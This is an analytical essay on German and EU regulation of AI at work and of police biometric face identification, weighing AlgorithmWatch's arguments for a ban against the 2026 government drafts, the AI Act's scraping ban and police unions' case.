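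AlgorithmWatch's *Managed by the algorithm* describes software that discards CVs or sets shifts, and warns that employers can also use such systems for surveillance. The organisation's Swiss branch, AlgorithmWatch CH, explains that a hiring program can discriminate without using origin, age or gender, because language skills, experience and education can reveal them. It also cites an AlgorithmWatch experiment in which Facebook showed a job advert for truck drivers mostly to men and one for childcare workers mostly to women. People can therefore miss out on a job before they apply, in which case they receive no rejection that they could ask about.

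According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Algorithmic discrimination in the world of work*, the EU research project FINDHR is looking for ways to counter such discrimination in hiring.

### What employers must disclose and what works councils can demand

The AI Act treats much of the AI used to hire and manage workers as high-risk. Annex III includes systems that target job adverts, filter applications or assess candidates, and systems used to decide on promotion and dismissal, monitor performance or allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Before using such a system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

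Sombetzki's register would do little for employees of private companies, because it covers only public authorities. Private employers generally don't have to register their use of high-risk systems in the EU database either. A rejected applicant could find the maker's description of a hiring program there, but not a list of the employers that use it.

Germany could go further, because Article 2(11) expressly allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allows collective agreements to do the same. The objection that national rules would fragment the single market is therefore weaker for AI at work than for most other private uses of AI.

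German works councils, which employees can elect in private companies with at least five staff, already have strong rights. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The employer must inform the council when it plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess the system. The council also has a say when AI draws up guidelines for selecting staff. In episode 122 of *Systemrelevant*, a podcast from the trade unions' Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the labour lawyer Johanna Wenckebach praised the first company agreements on AI as proof that workplaces were finding solutions.

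The bricklayer has no works council to examine the Employment Agency's program for him, which is a good reason for a public register to cover the state's systems first. But many companies have no works council either, and their employees depend much more on what the employer tells them.

Employers complain that the works councils' rights slow down the introduction of ordinary software. German courts require the council's agreement for any program that can monitor employees, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. This is a real burden for a company that only wants a new calendar, but the complaint is weaker when the software ranks employees for dismissal.

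In October 2024 the labour and interior ministries circulated a draft employee data act, which would have set detailed rules on monitoring, profiling and AI at work. Employers' associations objected that it added bureaucracy to already strict data protection law. The governing coalition collapsed the following month, and the draft never reached parliament. The KI-MIG doesn't include the draft's rules, but it extends the Whistleblower Protection Act to breaches of the AI Act, so employees who report a banned emotion recognition system now have protection against reprisals.

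The European Parliament is also pressing for new rules. On 17 December 2025 it adopted a resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, with recommendations to the Commission. The Commission, which alone can propose an EU law on the subject, does not have to follow them.

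## Biometric identification: the case for a ban in Germany

For most AI in public offices, Sombetzki asks for independent supervision and more openness. For remote biometric identification she asks for a ban.

Police can use biometric identification in three ways, and the AI Act treats each differently. They can compare live camera pictures from a railway station with a list of wanted people. They can search a database for the people who appear in a recording made days earlier. Or they can search the internet for pictures and recordings of someone whose face or voice they already have.

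### What the AI Act forbids and what it leaves to Germany

Article 5 bans live identification but lets police use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. The full ban applies unless a member state passes a law permitting these exceptions, and that law may be narrower than the Act.

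The AI Act allows people to be identified from recordings but classifies this as high-risk. Under Article 26(10), police searching for a suspect or a convicted person need approval within 48 hours, except when they first identify a potential suspect. Every search must be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and a match alone can't justify a decision that harms someone. States may adopt stricter rules here too. The Act's conditions apply only from December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

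Live and later identification are hard to separate. In 2024 an alliance against face recognition pointed out that many live streams stay online as videos, which police could analyse minutes after the broadcast. AlgorithmWatch's *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur „Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung“* (2024), which it filed for the alliance, notes that the Act warns against using later identification to get round the live ban but sets no minimum delay.

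Searches of the internet count as later identification if they use AI, but they also conflict with Article 5(1)(e), which bans AI that creates or expands face recognition databases by untargeted scraping and has no exception for serious crime.

### Her demand for a ban in the KI-MIG

In her March 2026 statement, Sombetzki asked for a ban on remote biometric identification and criticised the KI-MIG bill for not spelling out the Act's existing prohibitions. Only the ban would have changed much, because the prohibitions already bind German police directly and repeating them in German law could at most make them easier to find. A national ban could remove the exceptions for live identification and forbid the searches of recordings that the Act allows.

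The Left's members of parliament made this case more precisely the day before. In *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), they asked the government to use the opening clauses in Articles 5(5) and 26(10) to ban automated biometric recognition in public places. They argued that people who feel watched stay away from demonstrations, and that false matches add up. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, a system that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would produce about 100 false alarms daily. More accurate software would weaken only the argument about false matches.

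The Bundestag passed the KI-MIG without a ban. By then Sombetzki had extended her demand to private users. The two opening clauses concern law enforcement, so they would not be enough to ban private use, but EU data protection law lets member states add their own conditions for biometric data.

### Do German police already have a legal basis?

Sombetzki wrote in March that German law contained no basis for law enforcement to use remote biometric identification, either live or afterwards. She added that authorities repeatedly stretched existing powers to justify it.

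This was already too sweeping as a statement about all of Germany. Hesse had changed its police law to allow live face recognition, and its police have used the technology around Frankfurt's main station since summer 2025. Sombetzki could reply that Hesse's law is for preventing dangers, not prosecuting crimes, but the AI Act counts both as law enforcement.

Her claim about recordings is harder to judge. According to *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, police may compare photos of wanted people with their own databases. She presumably objects that general rules on data matching, written without face recognition in mind, are too weak a basis for this. Vogtschmidt and colleagues also point to Saxony, where police admitted using face recognition in 21 investigations.

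Federal law has since moved further from her position. In July 2026 the Bundestag voted to let the Federal Police use live face recognition, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The reform needed a majority of all members and got it only at the second attempt, on 25 September, according to n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). In Baden-Württemberg, the interior ministry wants remote identification in response to the attack on Berlin's Pride parade, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Biometrische Fernidentifikation*.

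### The ministries' drafts of March 2026

In 2024, after several terrorist attacks, the previous government already proposed a "security package" with similar powers to search for faces on the internet. The bill that would have given these powers to the federal criminal police (BKA) failed in the Bundesrat, and the coalition collapsed soon afterwards.

Its successor tried again. The interior ministry's draft dates from 9 March 2026, and the justice ministry published its own three days later. As Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, set out on 2 April, the drafts would let four groups of authorities search public internet data for a face or voice:

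- The BKA could identify or locate people, investigate the facts of a case and look for links between crimes or threats.
- The Federal Police could search in order to avert dangers.
- Criminal investigators could identify or locate suspects and witnesses, or investigate the facts of a case.
- The migration office (BAMF) could check the identity or nationality of foreigners without a valid passport or substitute document.

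The drafts allow later matching but not live matching. Authorities would have to delete the data immediately after a search unless it gave them a concrete lead. They could not use material from the core of a person's private life, and searches in criminal cases would be limited to a list of serious offences.

An authority that lacked the technology could send its data to public bodies or private companies, in Germany or abroad, including outside the EU.

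### An example: the unknown witness

Suppose a man is stabbed to death at a tram stop in Leipzig. A camera shows a woman standing three metres away, but she leaves before the police arrive. Nobody suspects her of anything. The police compare her picture with their own database and don't find her.

Under the justice ministry's draft, the police could search the internet for a woman's face. Software would turn her face into a template, a string of numbers that describes its features, and compare it with templates of faces from millions of web pages. If it found her in the background of a photo from a trade union rally and the caption named her employer, an officer could call her at work two days later.

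She might be the witness who solves the case. But the police have also learned that she attends union rallies, and the duty to delete doesn't help her, because they are using the photo as a lead. The search also covered everyone else in the database. If the software had picked out a woman who looked like her, the officer would have called the wrong person.

The AI Act gives the witness little protection. Its approval requirement for later identification refers to searches for suspects and convicted people, so under that wording the police wouldn't need approval to look for her.

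German law already lets the police publish her picture instead and ask the public for help. This could be worse for the witness, since everyone in Leipzig would see her face in connection with a killing. The internet search is more discreet for her but intrudes more on everybody else, and Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann base their case for a ban mainly on that intrusion.

### Why the search needs a database

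Their argument from EU law has three premises: a useful internet search needs a database prepared in advance, building that database needs AI, and Article 5(1)(e) bans AI that builds it by untargeted scraping. If all three hold, the police can't lawfully build the tool that the drafts depend on.

The evidence that biometric identification requires a database comes from an expert opinion that AlgorithmWatch commissioned from Dirk Lewandowski of Hamburg University of Applied Sciences in 2025. Finding one face among millions requires a database, unlike comparing two given pictures. Lewandowski counted even a temporary, searchable collection as a database and then looked for ways to identify faces without one.

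A program that started crawling the web only when a request came in would need months or years, and the web would change in the meantime. Searching only a few sites would miss many results, and even one large platform can hold billions of pictures. Few platforms offer official interfaces, and those limit access. Ordinary image search engines find similar-looking pictures or matching words, which rarely lead to the right person.

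The Bundestag's research service asked three more experts, who agreed on all the main points. They added that the information might be stored in another form, such as the internal weights of a neural network, or held by another company. Either arrangement would still require a database.

The research service qualified the word "practical". Investigators often know a place, a date or a circle of friends, and in a murder case they may accept a slow and incomplete search. Police in Leipzig, for example, could download the photos from one union's website and compare them in an afternoon. The first premise therefore holds for searches of the whole internet, which make the new powers attractive, but not for every search the drafts would permit.

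### Does the AI Act ban that database?

The second premise is weaker. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann say that only AI can extract the biometric patterns from the pictures. The Bundestag's research service disagrees, saying that ordinary crawlers can collect pictures and older algorithms can measure faces without AI. It quotes a legal scholar, Rückert, who concludes that the ban does not cover databases built this way.

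Modern face search relies on neural networks, and police are unlikely to buy a system that doesn't. But a developer could still collect the pictures with a plain crawler and use AI only afterwards to turn them into templates. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban in Article 5(1)(e) doesn't apply if the scraping doesn't involve AI. A strict reading would leave the ban with little effect, because collecting pictures seldom requires AI. A court could well avoid that result by treating collection and analysis as one system.

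Whether the scraping is "untargeted" depends on how the police do it. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible without aiming at particular people. A general database would fit that description. The drafts' conditions don't change this, since they govern the search, not the earlier collection of data. A separate database for each case, limited to a defined group, would probably be legal. The research service doubts that police would find this workable, and some legal scholars would still call the scraping untargeted if the group were very large.

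The ban in Article 5(1)(e) does not cover voices, because it mentions only facial images. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann object to matching voices as well as faces, but this part of their argument applies only to faces, so a database of voices from podcasts would need a different objection.

The government can't rely on the national security exemption for the drafts as a whole either. The exemption covers systems used exclusively for national security, such as fighting terrorism. Software also used to find witnesses or check asylum seekers doesn't qualify.

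The research service concludes that the legal assessment depends on the technical design, which the June 2025 drafts it examined described too vaguely to judge. The March 2026 drafts still refer only to an "automated application". Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann have the better argument on a general face database built with AI, but their claim that the powers as such violate EU law goes too far.

### Searching a database that somebody else built

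At a Bundestag hearing on 21 September 2026, Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, praised the option of using outside providers such as PimEyes, a face search engine open to anyone. The authorities would then not have to collect and store the pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, objects that such providers break the same rule.

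The wording leaves some room for Link's view. Article 5(1)(e) bans the sale and use of AI systems that create or expand the databases, but doesn't expressly ban searching them. If a provider's collection and search software form a single system, a police search uses that system and is therefore illegal. If the two are separate, the police could argue that they only search the resulting database. No EU court has decided this.

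Moving the search abroad doesn't solve the problem. The AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU if somebody uses their system's results in the EU. But it exempts foreign public authorities that help under a police cooperation agreement with adequate safeguards, so a request to a foreign police force might be legal where a contract with a company in Dubai is not.

Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann rely on a broader principle, that a state bound by the rule of law may not use illegal services. German courts don't always apply it. The Federal Constitutional Court, for example, has let prosecutors base a search warrant on stolen bank data from Liechtenstein. But buying a disc of stolen data once is different from passing a law that lets police regularly buy from a business that breaks the law every day.

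Their main example of such a business is Clearview AI, an American company that sells police access to a huge collection of scraped images of faces. The Dutch data protection authority fined it 30.5 million euros, the French, Greek and Italian authorities fined it 20 million euros each, and the British regulator fined it 7.5 million pounds.

The fines show that regulators consider the business illegal under data protection law, though not necessarily under the AI Act. The fines have also done little to stop it. France fined Clearview another 5.2 million euros in 2023 for not complying. A British tribunal cancelled the UK fine that year for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal overturned the decision in October 2025 and sent the case back. If large fines can't make such a company obey European regulators, a German police force can hardly make sure that it deletes a witness's picture.

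### The constitutional argument

Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann also argue that the drafts violate the right to informational self-determination, under which people can in principle decide what happens to their data. The searches are secret and affect everyone whose face or voice is online, almost all of whom have given the police no reason to look for them. The pictures may show people at a demonstration, a religious service or a child's birthday party. The right still protects people when the pictures are public, especially if software derives a template from them that the person shown can never change.

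They cite the Constitutional Court's 2008 and 2018 rulings on automatic licence plate readers. In 2018 the court held that a plate check interferes with the rights of every driver it records, even if there is no match and the police delete the number at once. If so, scanning a face must also interfere with a person's rights, and the government's strongest safeguard, deleting the data afterwards, can't undo that.

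But the court allowed plate readers for sufficiently important purposes and under clear rules. It did the same in its 2023 ruling on automated police data analysis, which the two authors also cite. These cases show that a face search needs a strong justification and tight limits, but they don't rule out parliament writing a constitutional law that allows one.

The government also cites the plate rulings in support of its bills. At the September hearing, the police law scholar Markus Löffelmann rejected this, arguing that faces deserve more protection than number plates. According to Köver, he considered the bills' thresholds and procedural safeguards inadequate. In its *Stellungnahme der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte e.V* (2026), the civil rights organisation GFF called the justice ministry's draft largely unconstitutional.

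Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann argue less convincingly that the list of serious offences can't limit the searches because parliament keeps extending it. The same list limits phone tapping, so their argument would rule that out too, and it needs more support than they give it.

### The case for the new powers

Police unions argue that crime has moved online and that police powers have not kept up. In its comments on the justice ministry's draft, the detectives' union BDK (2026) says that offenders prepare, organise and commit crimes digitally, in networks that often cross borders. The DPolG says that federal and state police have urgently needed automated matching for some time, though it wants the laws rewritten so that officers can understand them. Alexander Poitz of the GdP told the Bundestag that the bills clearly separate public data from private communication and allow access only for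 a specific reason.

The case of Daniela Klette illustrates this argument. An alleged member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, she had been in hiding for decades when a journalist used the face search engine PimEyes in 2023 and found her in photos of a Berlin capoeira club. The police arrested her in Berlin in February 2024, but they had no clear power to make the same search.

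It is hard to explain to people why a journalist may look for a wanted terrorist in this way and the police may not. Sombetzki would answer that nobody should be able to, which is why her ban covers private users as well. Limiting such searches to fugitives like Klette would meet many of the objections about witnesses and asylum seekers, but not the one about the database, because PimEyes had to collect images of millions of other people before anyone could use it to find her.

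In its comments on the interior ministry's draft, the detectives' union BDK (2026) concedes that effective matching requires access to large, structured reference databases. It adds that Europe has no system that meets the needs of the police, and concludes that outside providers are indispensable for now. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann start from the same facts but conclude that the police should not have the power.

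### What became of the drafts

In late April 2026 the cabinet agreed on three bills. When the Bundestag first debated them in July, campaigners from AlgorithmWatch and other groups protested outside with a papier-mâché interior minister and a giant surveillance camera. A petition against the bills had gathered more than 167,000 signatures (Baack 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*).

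Sombetzki was one of eight experts at the hearing on 21 September. She said the bills created "the technical precondition for the blanket tracking of all people in public space" and warned that people would withdraw from public life for fear of attracting police attention. According to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026), opinions ranged from approval to complete rejection, and almost all the experts other than the police representatives wanted changes.

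The Bundestag had not voted on the three bills at that point, and it is unconfirmed whether it has since. Four days later it passed a separate bill, the Federal Police Act, so it approved live face recognition for the Federal Police before it had approved the internet search.
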